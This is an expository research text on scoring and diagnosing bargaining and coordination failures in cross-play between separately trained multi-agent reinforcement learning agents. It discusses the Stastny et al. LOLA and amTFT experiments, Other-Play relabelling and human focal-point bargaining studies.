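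Measuring waste against the frontier still involves some judgement about who should get what. Clyman (1995), in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, argues that every measure of joint performance favours particular distributions in some settings, and so can reward negotiators for acting against their own interests. Suppose player 1 could get either (3.5, 1), which wastes about 8 per cent against the frontier, or (2, 2), which wastes nothing. Player 1's principal would prefer the first, but ranking agents by waste would favour the second. The rate is therefore suitable for describing a pair's outcome but is a bad target for training one member of the pair, and a low rate does not mean that an agent served its principal well.

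### The normalised score of 2021

In their November 2021 paper, Stastny and colleagues wanted to compare games with different payoffs without committing themselves to one welfare function. They chose a set W of welfare functions, scored each outcome under every function in the set and kept the highest score:

score(π) = max over w in W of (w(π) − w(πᵈ)) / (w* − w(πᵈ))

Here π is the pair of policies, πᵈ is a pair that has failed to cooperate, and w* is the highest value of w that any pair can reach. For the amTFT agents, the set of welfare functions contained the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions.

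This corrects the treatment of (2, 2). With the utilitarian and egalitarian functions in the set, (4, 1) scores 1 on the first and (2, 2) scores 1 on the second. (The egalitarian function is easier to calculate than the inequity-averse one, which depends on the weight β.)

The score depends on which welfare functions are in the set, however. A pair that alternates between the concerts gets (3, 1.5), which is also efficient. It reaches 4.5/5 of the best utilitarian value and 1.5/2 of the best egalitarian value, so it scores 0.9. Adding the Nash function to the set raises the score to 1, even though the agents behave the same way. Adding a function can never lower a score, so a tester with a large enough set could make many outcomes look successful. The tester should fix the set before seeing any cross-play results.

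Taking the highest score also hides which principle produced it. The 0.92 from one seating in the bargaining Coin Game could be 92 per cent of the best utilitarian value or of the best inequity-averse value, and these could leave the two players with quite different payoffs.

### What counts as complete failure

Every score that subtracts a disagreement payoff depends on what the tester counts as complete failure. Stastny and colleagues used (0, 0) for both versions of the Coin Game, but agents score 0 in the original through ordinary selfishness, by grabbing every coin, and in the bargaining version through complete sabotage, by blocking each other. Two agents in the bargaining version that ignored each other and collected only their own Disagreement coins would score above 0 without cooperating.

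A small change to this baseline can greatly change a score. The appendix to the 2021 paper gives the payoffs for mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as (−3, −3), while the payoff table in the March draft gives (−2, −2). The later experiments may have used different payoffs. But if a tester used −3 as the baseline in a game where mutual defection gave each agent −2, agents that always defected would score (−4 + 6)/(−2 + 6), or 0.5, under the utilitarian function, instead of 0.

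In some games, disagreeing leaves the players worse off than not playing. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, use a game in which two players each choose which of them should get each disk. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they don't, each loses 20 per cent of that value. If they disagree about a disk worth 10, each loses 2, so their combined payoff is 14 lower than if they had agreed. That loss is 140 per cent of the available surplus if the disagreement point is (0, 0), and 100 per cent if it is (−2, −2). Aharon and colleagues avoid choosing a disagreement point by reporting the number of missed equilibria and the total payoff lost, but a total in points is hard to compare with results from another game.

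The Nash function multiplies the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If both players end up 1 below those payoffs, the product is +1, the same as if both had gained 1. The tester should therefore exclude outcomes below the disagreement point, as with the utilitarian function.

### Scoring each pair before averaging

The score can also depend on whether we average before or after scoring. Suppose half the pairs always go to Bach and the other half always go to Stravinsky. With the utilitarian and egalitarian functions in the set, every pair has a normalised score of 1, so the average score is 1. Averaging the payoffs first gives (3, 1.5), which scores 0.9.

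The LOLA results show how much this can matter. Scoring the self-play averages with the same two functions gives 0.81, but the average of the individual scores would have been about 0.895 if the agents in each successful run had gone to one concert throughout. We can't tell from the published averages which figure is right for these runs, because some of the agents took turns.

The first two measures in the LOLA table don't have this problem, because in that game they are linear in the payoffs. The problem does affect the frontier score when the frontier bends, and any ratio when the amount at stake varies. If one negotiation over 10 points breaks down and another over 90 points succeeds fully, the average waste per negotiation is 50 per cent, but the pair has lost only 10 per cent of the points. Either figure may be useful, and the tester should state which one they report.

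### What to report

If the tester publishes both players' payoffs for every cell, anyone can recalculate the waste with a different measure. But averages alone don't show how the losses are distributed across runs. The 10.5 per cent waste in LOLA self-play could mean that about four runs in 40 failed completely or that every run wasted about a tenth of the surplus. In the March draft's plot, almost all the self-play points lie close to the frontier, so the first explanation is more likely.

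The report should give the agreement rate alongside the waste rate, so that readers can distinguish breakdowns from unclaimed surplus. It should also name the measure, the disagreement point and any set of welfare functions used. When the tester can calculate the bargaining problem's frontier, the frontier score is the best headline figure. In larger games, the loss relative to self-play is often the only measure available, and the report should then include the self-play payoffs next to it.

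Each rate also needs an interval that reflects the number of training runs. To get one, the tester can draw S runs at random from the original S, allowing repeats, and rebuild the matrix from them, leaving out any cell that pairs a run with its own copy. The tester then recalculates the waste and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. This doesn't work with three runs, because one resample in nine contains the same run three times and leaves no cross-play cells. If the agents and their partners come from different pools, the tester resamples each pool separately. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) evaluates each training method with 50 partners that its agents never trained with, so separate resampling would suit its design.

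The March draft gives no interval for the LOLA averages, which come from 40 randomly drawn cross-play pairs. If those pairs were independent, the standard error of the 55 per cent waste would be at most about 8 percentage points, but runs that appear in several pairs could make it larger. The 5-point difference between the first two measures is smaller than this standard error, while the 44.5-point difference between self-play and cross-play on the frontier score is more than five times the standard error.

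## What the first experiments found in small games

Stastny and colleagues introduced this test in 2021. They trained agents on two matrix games for their March draft and added two grid games for the November paper, which they presented at workshops of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The agents were tiny by today's standards. Some consisted of a few probabilities, and the rest were small neural networks. The games are so simple that we can often use the published payoffs to work out what the agents must have done.

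The settings changed between the March draft and the November paper, so their results should be kept separate. For example, the tit-for-tat agents trained on Bach or Stravinsky in 100-round episodes for the draft and 20-round episodes for the paper.

### Four games and two algorithms

The November paper covers four games, two of which are bargaining problems.

| Game | Social dilemma | Asymmetric bargaining problem |
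|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In each game, Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with LOLA, in which each learner takes into account the other's next learning step. They trained others with amTFT, which follows a plan chosen by a welfare function and punishes a partner that gains by departing from it. In the matrix games, LOLA could calculate expected payoffs exactly from the agents' probabilities, but on the grids it had to estimate them from play. The LOLA agents trained on the grids for 2,048,000 episodes of 40 steps, and the amTFT agents for 4,000 episodes of 100 steps.

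The researchers then compared self-play with cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and between agents with different ones. They used a utilitarian welfare function and an inequity-averse one, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards. The researchers never paired a LOLA agent with an amTFT agent.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game serve as comparisons. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the players equal payoffs and the largest total, so it is the best outcome under both welfare functions. If agents from separate runs cooperate in that game but fail in a bargaining problem, separate training alone can't explain the failure.

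### LOLA agents in the March draft

Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA 40 times on a repeated, asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky. In self-play, nearly all the runs ended close to (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), the payoffs from always choosing Bach, taking turns and always choosing Stravinsky, respectively.

The researchers then drew 40 cross-play pairs at random. The average payoffs imply that these agents chose different concerts in about 55 per cent of rounds, up from about 10 per cent in self-play. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every cross-play pair of LOLA agents cooperated, according to the November paper.

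The averages show no sign of the mutual punishment that Stastny and colleagues suggested as a cause. In self-play the agents went to each concert about equally often, so if they had ignored their new partners and repeated their old behaviour, they would have mismatched in about half of all rounds. The observed rate of 55 per cent is well within sampling error of half. Agents that punished any departure should have mismatched more often, because an agent that alternates and one that always chooses Bach would match half the time if neither reacted, and less often once either retaliated.

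The LOLA result also doesn't show whether the agents failed because they disagreed about fairness or because they had learned conflicting arbitrary conventions. Distinguishing the two would have required a game such as pure coordination, in which the players have nothing to dispute but can still settle on different conventions. LOLA agents might well have failed there too. The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma does show that a method can produce agents that cooperate reliably across runs in one game and fail about half the time in another with the same number of players and actions.

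### Tit-for-tat agents in the March draft

The amTFT experiment gives clearer evidence about norms, because the researchers chose each agent's welfare function in advance. They used 40 training runs and reported standard errors below 0.01 for all the average payoffs in this table.

| Pair in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
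| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In each of the last three rows, the paired agents come from different runs. Agents with the same norms did almost as well as in self-play, while those with different norms got nothing. The difference in norms must therefore account for nearly all of the loss in the last row.

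Utilitarian agents earned slightly less with partners from another training run than in self-play. Their payoffs imply that they mismatched in about 3 of every 100 rounds with these partners, compared with about 0.2 in self-play. If one of 40 pairs had failed in every round, player 1's standard error would have been about 0.1, ten times the reported limit. The mismatches were therefore probably spread over many pairs, perhaps with a few in each episode.

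Agents with different norms almost never matched. Player 1 gets at least 2 whenever the players choose the same concert, so an average payoff that rounds to 0.00 means they matched in fewer than one round in 400. This fits the deadlock described earlier, in which each agent keeps to its own concert and neither detects cheating. The experiment's main contribution was to show that training reliably produces plans rigid enough to cause this deadlock.

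The near-perfect results for matching norms depend partly on which norms the researchers chose. Under each of these norms, agents go to the same concert every time, so two agents with the same norm have nothing else to coordinate. Under the Nash function, the best outcome is an even mix of the two concerts, so agents trained on it would have to take turns. If half the runs started with Bach and half with Stravinsky, about half of the pairs from different runs would alternate out of step and get nothing, even though they agreed about fairness.

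In the March version, the inequity-averse function also had separate weights for when player 1 is ahead and when player 2 is ahead, so it was impartial only if the two weights were equal. This makes no difference in Bach or Stravinsky, where player 1 never falls behind, but it could in a game where either player can fall behind. The November version has a single weight.

### The Coin Game results

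In November, Stastny and colleagues compared the games on their normalised score, which runs from 0 to 1. Agents from separate runs typically cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones.

For the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, they also published the scores of the amTFT pairings separately. All the scores below come from cross-play.

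| | Second agent utilitarian | Second agent inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| First agent utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| First agent inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Nearly all the failure is in one of the two cells where the agents have different norms. A pair's score is the better of its results under the two welfare functions, so a score of 0.12 means the pair earned at most 12 per cent of the largest possible total. When the norms were swapped, the agents did about as well as two inequity-averse agents and better than two utilitarian ones.

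The rules of the game may explain this. The players can collect a Cooperation coin only together. Suppose, for illustration, that each Cooperation coin is worth 3 to red and 1 to blue, and each Disagreement coin is worth 2 to the player of its colour. The utilitarian plan is to collect every Cooperation coin, which favours red, while under the inequity-averse plan, blue sometimes takes a blue Disagreement coin.

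If red is utilitarian and blue is inequity-averse, blue will sometimes take a Disagreement coin and earn 2 when red's plan would have given it 1. Red's algorithm counts the difference as blue's gain from cheating, and after enough such gains, red starts to punish blue. Red can do this by waiting, because blue can't collect a Cooperation coin alone and can't take a red Disagreement coin once one is on the grid. A single punishing agent can therefore halt the game, which would explain a score as low as 0.12.

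When red is inequity-averse and blue is utilitarian, red sometimes holds back so that blue can take a Disagreement coin, but blue heads for the Cooperation coin instead. Blue gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have received under red's plan, and red gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have received under blue's. Each player has lost by departing from the other's plan, so neither algorithm treats the departure as cheating or punishes it. The players waste some time, but the score of 0.92 suggests that they soon go back to collecting Cooperation coins together.

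By this account, the agents clash when each follows the norm that favours itself and get along when each follows the norm that favours its partner. This is still an inference, because Stastny and colleagues report that some agents punished moves that served an impartial welfare function but don't say in which pairing this happened. They also don't specify which player gains more from the Cooperation coin or which player the rows of the table represent. A simple test would be to give the larger payoff from the Cooperation coin to the other player and retrain the agents. If the account is right, the low score should move to the opposite mixed pairing.

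### When generosity also fails

The same interpretation fails in Bach or Stravinsky. In the March draft, a utilitarian agent and an inequity-averse agent got (0, 0) whichever was player 1. When player 1 is inequity-averse and player 2 is utilitarian, player 1 goes to Stravinsky and player 2 goes to Bach. Each goes to the concert its partner prefers, so they miss each other.

The Nash demand game behaves more like the Coin Game. The next table compares the three games, using the earlier demand game example, in which one norm splits 100 into 60 and 40 and the other reverses the shares. The last row is based on the assumption that the low Coin Game score came from the pairing in which each agent favours itself.

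| Game | Each norm favours its own agent | Each norm favours the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nash demand game | Both demand 60 and get nothing | Both demand 40 and leave 20 unclaimed |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Score of 0.12 | Score of 0.92 |

Two generous agents do well only if the game allows both to concede at once. The demand game allows this because two small claims fit within the sum being divided. Bach or Stravinsky requires the players to make the same choice, so they do as badly when both concede as when both insist on their own preference.

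If the account above is right, two principals that each choose a norm out of self-interest should expect a Coin Game score closer to 0.12 than to 0.92.

### Limits of the evidence

Stastny and colleagues left some runs out of the November results and did not report how many. They discarded utilitarian agents that had learned the egalitarian outcome, which makes the contrast between norms sharper than it would be in practice. For example, if one utilitarian run in ten had learned to choose Stravinsky and stayed in the sample, about 18 per cent of pairs with supposedly matching norms would have failed to agree, and about 10 per cent of pairs with supposedly different norms would have agreed.

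The evidence from the bargaining Coin Game comes almost entirely from amTFT, because the LOLA agents labelled utilitarian barely differed from the egalitarian ones. The amTFT scores have no standard errors, and the November paper doesn't give the number of runs. The gap between 0.12 and 0.92 is unlikely to be noise, but the gap between 0.92 and 0.95 could be. The 0.82 for two utilitarian agents is harder to dismiss as noise. One possible cause is that the utilitarian plan allows no Disagreement coins, so an agent that takes one by mistake appears to be cheating and may trigger punishment.

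Every agent also required information about the other player's rewards. Exact LOLA needed it only during training, but amTFT needed it during play as well. A firm could deploy an amTFT agent against a rival's agent only if it knew, or could estimate, the rival agent's rewards. Wrong estimates could add another failure to those found here, because amTFT could mistake cooperation for cheating.

All the games had two players, and the designed norms were two of the many that principals might choose. In Bach or Stravinsky, those two norms lie at opposite ends of the range of efficient agreements, so the complete failure reported in the March draft is the worst case. The experiments therefore show that incompatible norms can destroy the whole surplus, but they do not estimate how often principals would choose norms that far apart.

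### Related tests since 2021

It is unclear whether another group has repeated these experiments with the same games and norms, but later researchers have developed the method of testing. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat each training algorithm as a strategy in a larger game. They repeatedly sample payoff tables from runs with different seeds, so the tables reflect both self-play and cross-play, and use resampling to measure uncertainty. Applying this method to the 2021 games would show how much the results depend on which runs were sampled.

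*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) includes a cross-play test of methods that, like LOLA, train agents to influence how their counterparts learn. The game was a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and scores were averaged over five seeds. Agents trained with the Shaper method scored 16.48 against other Shaper agents, and agents trained with M-FOS scored 16.25 against other M-FOS agents. When Shaper agents were paired with M-FOS agents, they scored 7.32 and the M-FOS agents scored 5.08.

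That test showed that agents trained with different algorithms can do badly together even in a social dilemma with one obvious way to cooperate. This qualifies the reassuring Prisoner's Dilemma results of 2021, which came only from pairs trained with the same algorithm. The test isn't a replication, though, because it didn't vary the agents' ideas of fairness.

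## Finding out why a pair failed

A tester can't tell what to change from a low score in the cross-play matrix alone. If two agents failed because they had learned different arbitrary conventions, a better training method might fix the problem. But it would only make each agent follow its own idea of fairness more reliably if their principals had chosen different ones. The LOLA agents' payoffs in 2021 fit either explanation.

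Five causes are worth checking, and several can affect the same pair.

| Cause | In the matrix | In the record of play | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent policy | Low scores with every partner, usually in self-play too | Missed coins, aimless movement | Pair the agent with a scripted partner that accepts its terms |
| Arbitrary convention | Groups of runs that agree only among themselves, though all earn the same in self-play | Each agent is consistent, but they use different signals or choices | Relabel equivalent actions |
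| Rival norms | High scores between runs with the same norm, low scores between runs with different norms | Each agent's moves serve one welfare function | Compare same-norm with different-norm pairs |
| Fair move punished as defection | Often one bad seating and one good one | Payoffs collapse after a particular move, recover, then collapse again | Remove punishment and replay |
| Hard bargaining | High scores with partners that concede, low scores with partners that don't | The agent holds out for whatever favours its seat | Swap roles |

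### Checking that the agents can play

Hu and colleagues tried several training methods for Hanabi besides Other-Play. With one of them, the simplest agents scored 1.04 points out of 25 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play. They did no worse in cross-play because they could hardly play the game in either setting.

An agent with a good self-play score may still handle some positions badly, because it may have practised only the ones its own partner led it into. The tester can check this by taking a position from a failed cross-play game and having the agent continue from there with its training partner. If the two recover, the agent can handle the position and the pairing caused the failure.

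A low self-play score can also come from competent agents that refuse to concede. In single-round Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents that hold out for different concerts score poorly together, but each would do perfectly well with a scripted partner that accepted its choice.

### Comparing pairs with the same norm and with different norms

When the designer has given each agent a welfare function, the tester can split the loss into two parts. The drop in payoff from self-play to cross-play between agents with the same welfare function is the loss from separate training, including the effects of arbitrary conventions and unfamiliar positions. The further drop when the paired agents have different welfare functions is the loss from that difference. For the tit-for-tat agents in the March 2021 draft, nearly all the loss was of the second kind.

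This comparison is harder to interpret when the random seed alone decided which outcome each run reached, because grouping the runs by outcome makes conventions that arose by chance look like competing norms. Changing the payoffs and retraining can distinguish the two. Suppose Stravinsky's payoffs rise from (2, 2) to (3, 3), giving it the larger total. Agents trained successfully on the utilitarian function will then choose Stravinsky in every run, while simple learners that follow their own rewards will still settle on Bach in some runs.

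### Swapping roles

A player 1 that always goes to Bach may be following the utilitarian function or holding out for its own best payoff. To tell which, the tester needs the agent that the same principal would use as player 2.

| What the principal trained for | As player 1 | As player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The largest total | Bach | Bach |
| The largest smaller payoff | Stravinsky | Stravinsky |
| The best deal for its own seat | Bach | Stravinsky |

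Only the hard bargainer chooses a different concert when it switches roles, because it insists on the concert it prefers in that role. Two hard bargainers from the same principal would therefore fail even with each other, so hard bargaining can cause failures on the diagonal of the matrix, where each principal's agents are paired together.

The test can't show whether a principal is sincere. A firm that adopts the utilitarian function as player 1 and the egalitarian one as player 2 will produce the same pattern as a firm that never thought about fairness.

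### Removing punishment

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a choice of agreement, a rule for judging whether someone has deviated from it, and a set of punishments for deviation. Two agents that favour the same agreement can therefore still clash if one mistakes a harmless move for cheating.

With amTFT agents, the tester can raise the punishment threshold so high that punishment never starts, then replay the same pair. If the score recovers, punishment caused the loss. This would test the explanation given earlier for the score of 0.12 in the bargaining Coin Game. Disabling punishment should change nothing in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, because the deadlock there involves no punishment.

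Any retaliation a LOLA agent has learned is part of its policy, so the tester has no separate threshold to adjust. They can instead edit the agent's observations, replacing the partner's last move with the move the agent's training partner would have made. If the agent cooperates after seeing the replacement but retaliates after seeing the real move, it has learned to punish the real move.

### Letting one agent go on learning

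The tester can also freeze one member of a failed pair and let the other continue training against it. They then compare the learner's final payoff with its payoff in its original training run.

If the two agents had settled on different levers, each worth 1, the learner switches to the frozen agent's lever and earns 1 again. If a player 1 from a Bach run learns against a frozen player 2 that always goes to Stravinsky, it learns to go to Stravinsky too, but earns 2 instead of 4. If player 1 is frozen instead, player 2 learns to go to Bach and earns 1 instead of 2. If each agent earns as much when it is the learner as it did in its own run, this indicates that the two had learned different conventions. If each recovers but earns less than in its own run, this indicates a conflict of interest. If the learner never recovers, the frozen agent may be incompetent or may punish indefinitely.

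This test doesn't distinguish a rival norm from hard bargaining, because a frozen policy offers the learner the same choice in both cases.

### How Other-Play removes arbitrary conventions

Relabelling is the most developed of these tests, because Hu and colleagues turned it into a training method called Other-Play. The method starts from a list of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, for instance, the designer can swap the names of two levers that have the same reward. In a room with the goal at its centre, the designer can mirror the map from left to right, as long as they also swap the actions "left" and "right".

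Let J(π₁, π₂) be the reward that both players receive, and let φ be a relabelling chosen at random from the list. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ(π₂) is player 2's policy after the relabelling. A policy scores well only if it works with every relabelled version of its partner.

To train this way, the program draws a separate relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode. One agent may see a lever as number 3 while the other sees it as number 8. The game stays the same, so the designer can add this step to almost any self-play algorithm.

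Hu and colleagues prove that a pair's average reward under Other-Play is the same as if each player independently picked a relabelled version of its policy at random. This is because relabelling both players in the same way doesn't change their reward, so only the difference between their labels matters.

In the earlier lever game with nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, a policy of always pulling one particular lever worth 1 has nine relabelled versions, so it averages 0.11 across them. The lever worth 0.9 has no equivalent, so pulling it earns 0.9 under every relabelling, and Other-Play selects it. Across 30 seeds, agents trained with Other-Play earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents they had not trained with, while self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

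In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to rearrange the five card colours. Adding Other-Play to the method described earlier raised its average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely changed its self-play score. Adding it to a stronger version, which also trained agents to predict whether a card was playable, raised the average cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07.

Some private codes survived Other-Play, which removes only the conventions that depend on labels the designer listed. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colours leaves that code intact because every colour means the same thing.

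If two trained Hanabi agents fail together, a tester can try all 120 ways of rearranging the colours that one of them sees and names. If one arrangement restores their score, the agents differed only in how they used the colour labels. This test is valid only for relabellings that leave the payoffs unchanged. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, swapping the two concerts for one agent would make a failed pair choose the same concert, but it would also hide the difference in payoffs that the agents may be disagreeing about.

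### When several policies are equally good

Hu and colleagues also argued that Other-Play is the best learning rule that separate designers could agree on. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* showed in 2021 that their proof assumes a single best policy, and that some games have several.

The paper formalises the problem as the label-free coordination game. The players are the principals, and each one's strategy is a learning algorithm. Each principal receives its own randomly relabelled copy of the same cooperative problem, trains a team on it and keeps one agent. The kept agents then play the original problem together, and all the principals receive the same payoff.

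A two-round lever game shows how Other-Play can fail. Two players each choose one of two levers, gaining 1 if they match and losing 1 if they don't. They then see each other's choice and play once more. In the first round they can only guess, so their expected payoff is 0. If they matched, they have a shared reference point and can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they didn't match, they guess again.

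Both plans are worth 0.5 on average, because the players match in the first round half the time and then gain 1. Since the plans are worth the same, Other-Play may learn either. When an agent that repeats meets one that switches, every match in the first round is followed by a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. If half the runs learned each plan, the cross-play average over many runs would be about 0.

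The paper's solution is to break ties. Each principal trains a batch of policies, scores each one in a way that doesn't depend on labels, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights computed the scores, and the program chose from up to 32 policies at a time. Cross-play payoffs came close to the best possible in both games tested. The paper also proves that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal in the label-free game.

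The paper then argues that this solution defeats the purpose, because all the principals have to use the same arbitrary scoring network, and if they could arrange that, they could have arranged to use the same convention. It proposes that principals in zero-shot coordination should share only general ideas about how to train, not seeds, parameters or code. It concedes that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

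Failure after Other-Play therefore doesn't prove that the agents have rival norms. In Hanabi, where players have no conflicting interests, a gap of more than 8 points remained between self-play and cross-play, and the paper suggests that ties may explain part of it.

### Why relabelling can't choose between (4, 1) and (2, 2)

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, swapping the names of the concerts would change the game, because the payoff (4, 1) would move to where (2, 2) was. Swapping the players as well would turn (4, 1) into (1, 4), which isn't a payoff in the game. The only relabelling that preserves the game is the one that leaves every label as it is, so Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play.

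If each agent learns from its own payoff, some runs will still end at Bach and others at Stravinsky. If the designer gives both agents the sum of the payoffs, Other-Play will favour Bach, where the sum is 5, over Stravinsky, where it is 4. If the designer gives both the smaller payoff, it will favour Stravinsky, where that payoff is 2, over Bach, where it is 1. In both cases the welfare function determines which outcome is favoured, and the relabelling has no effect on the result.

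The agents' difficulty also differs from the one in the lever game, where nothing distinguishes one lever worth 1 from another. In this game the payoffs identify each concert, but two principals who both know which is which can still want different ones.

The symmetric version, with payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), does have a relabelling, because exchanging both the players and the composers leaves the game unchanged. *A New Formalism* extends Other-Play to cover exchanges of players. In this game, the extended method would treat the two concerts as equivalent and rely on neither. In a single round without a shared coin, agents that maximised their total payoff this way would choose at random and average 1.25 each. Cross-play would be no worse than self-play, but the players would choose different concerts half the time.

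### The 2026 extension to separate rewards

Other-Play was designed for players that share one reward. Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL*, extended it to agents with separate rewards (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning). They simulated social networks of up to 1,000 agents that try to guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. Some agents receive a noisy private signal, and all see their neighbours' previous guesses. An agent can decline to guess.

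Each agent's reward is

α × accuracy + (1 − α) × conformity

A correct guess earns 0.1 for accuracy and a wrong one loses 0.2. The conformity score is the average over the agent's neighbours of 0.1 for each that makes the same guess and −0.2 for each that doesn't. The weight α sets how much accuracy counts.

Agents that value conformity could all learn to open with the same guess before hearing from anyone. To prevent this, Seier and colleagues randomly swapped 0 and 1 for each agent at the start of every episode and adjusted its private signal to match. Each agent maximised its own average reward over these relabellings, whereas the original method maximises a shared average. They also relabelled during evaluation, because doing so only in training could let unintended conventions return.

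One convention remained. When α is 0, the truth has no effect on rewards, but agents can still use their private signals to coordinate. They can all guess what their signals suggest, or all guess the opposite, and both plans earn the same. Relabelling can't break this tie either, so Seier and colleagues removed the private signals in that case.

The extension shows that random relabelling can work with separate rewards, but it doesn't test bargaining, because no agent in this game prefers agreement on 0 to agreement on 1 for its own sake. The populations also didn't converge to a Nash equilibrium, which makes it harder to say which conventions training would have settled on.

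### The case for ordinary equilibrium selection

Game theorists studied the choice among several equilibria long before anyone trained separate agents, and there is a good argument that bargaining failure is an instance of the same problem. Stastny and colleagues classify these failures as a subclass of equilibrium selection problems in their March 2021 draft. Two policies do badly together because they belong to different equilibria, whether the agents are choosing a lever or a concert.

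Norms don't obviously add anything to this account. Some game theorists define a norm as a device for selecting an equilibrium. On that definition, a utilitarian agent and an egalitarian one differ only in how they select an equilibrium. The LOLA agents failed about half the time even though nobody had given them a welfare function. Isoni et al. (2019) point out that the simplest tacit bargaining games are as symmetrical as pure coordination games, so classical theory can't distinguish between the equilibria in either kind of game.

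A general rule could also settle both kinds of game. Harsanyi and Selten proposed one in 1988 that selects an equilibrium without relying on arbitrary labels, even when the players' preferences conflict. *A New Formalism* describes this rule as infeasible to compute in large games, but that practical obstacle applies to cooperative games too.

The best evidence for this interpretation comes from experiments with people. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (*Focal Points and Bargaining*, 1993) had 16 groups of 12 people play a version of the Nash demand game for lottery tickets. Each ticket added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10. The available payoffs were asymmetric, so the four welfare functions gave clearly different divisions.

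| Bargaining solution | Player 1's tickets | Player 2's tickets | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 | 4.1 | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 | No |

Each group began with ten practice games against computer players whose demands gradually approached one of these divisions. The group's members then played 40 games among themselves, changing partners and alternating roles. The practice was enough to make them start these games close to the division they had been taught, although the utilitarian division was the hardest to teach.

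Groups taught the egalitarian or utilitarian division drifted away from it and ended at or near exact Nash equilibria of the game on their screens. The typical player responded to differences worth a fraction of a penny. Afterwards, the median player called fair a division close to the one the group had reached. The players' sense of fairness seems to have followed from their group's convention, the opposite of what we would expect if rival principles had driven their behaviour.

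People from different groups never met in the experiment, so it was not a cross-play test. If they had met straight after practice, a player 1 taught to demand 9.9 and a player 2 taught to demand 4.1 would have got nothing. If the other player 1 and player 2 from these groups had met, their demands of 4.1 and 2.1 would have gone through and left much unclaimed. Separately trained agents show the same pattern in the demand game.

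The rules contributed a lot to the drift. Binmore and colleagues let demands slightly above the limit succeed with some probability, which left only divisions near the Nash solution as equilibria. The Kalai-Smorodinsky division was also an equilibrium, because players could only move in small steps. If demands above the limit had always failed, every efficient division would have been an equilibrium, as both agreements are in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. People taught the egalitarian division might then have had no reason to leave it.

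### The case for a different problem

Stastny and colleagues accept the classification but call the problem "qualitatively different" from its fully cooperative version. Their March draft illustrates this by having two agents each announce a list of agreements they are willing to play. The program picks at random from the agreements on both lists. If there are none, each agent follows its default behavior.

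In a pure coordination game, an agent should always list every option, because it will get 1 whatever the other agent lists and so loses nothing by being flexible. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that list both concerts average (3, 1.5). Player 1 could have had 4 by listing only Bach, and player 2 could have had 2 by listing only Stravinsky, if the other still listed both. If both shorten their lists this way, they get nothing. The announcements solve the coordination problem, but they give each agent a reason to hold out for its preferred concert, and any remedy has to deal with that incentive.

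The same difference affects tie-breaking. In the two-round lever game, no principal cares whether the rule favours repeating or switching, but in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a rule that always selects the outcome with the larger total payoff gives player 2's principal 1 less per round than a rule that selects the more equal outcome. Torges's point about agents that have to bargain over a rule applies to their principals too.

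Human bargainers can also disagree for reasons that relabelling doesn't affect. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* explains that most experiments on focal points vary only the labels, because people are unlikely to prefer one label to another for its own sake. Payoffs and precedents are harder to interpret because they may also affect what people consider fair.

Suppose two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and player 1's prize is $30 while player 2's is $10. An equal split gives both the same chance of winning. Giving 25 tickets to player 1 and 75 to player 2 gives both the same expected winnings, $7.50. Player 1 does better under the equal split, and player 2 does better under the other. A player who knows only their own prize can't work out the second division.

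*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) examines how such knowledge affects bargaining. Economists had generally assumed that a game's formal description contains everything relevant to rational play, but earlier experiments had found that information the classical models left out mattered too. Roth and Murnighan found separate effects of which bargainers had particular information and of whether that information was common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other has it and knows that this is mutual.

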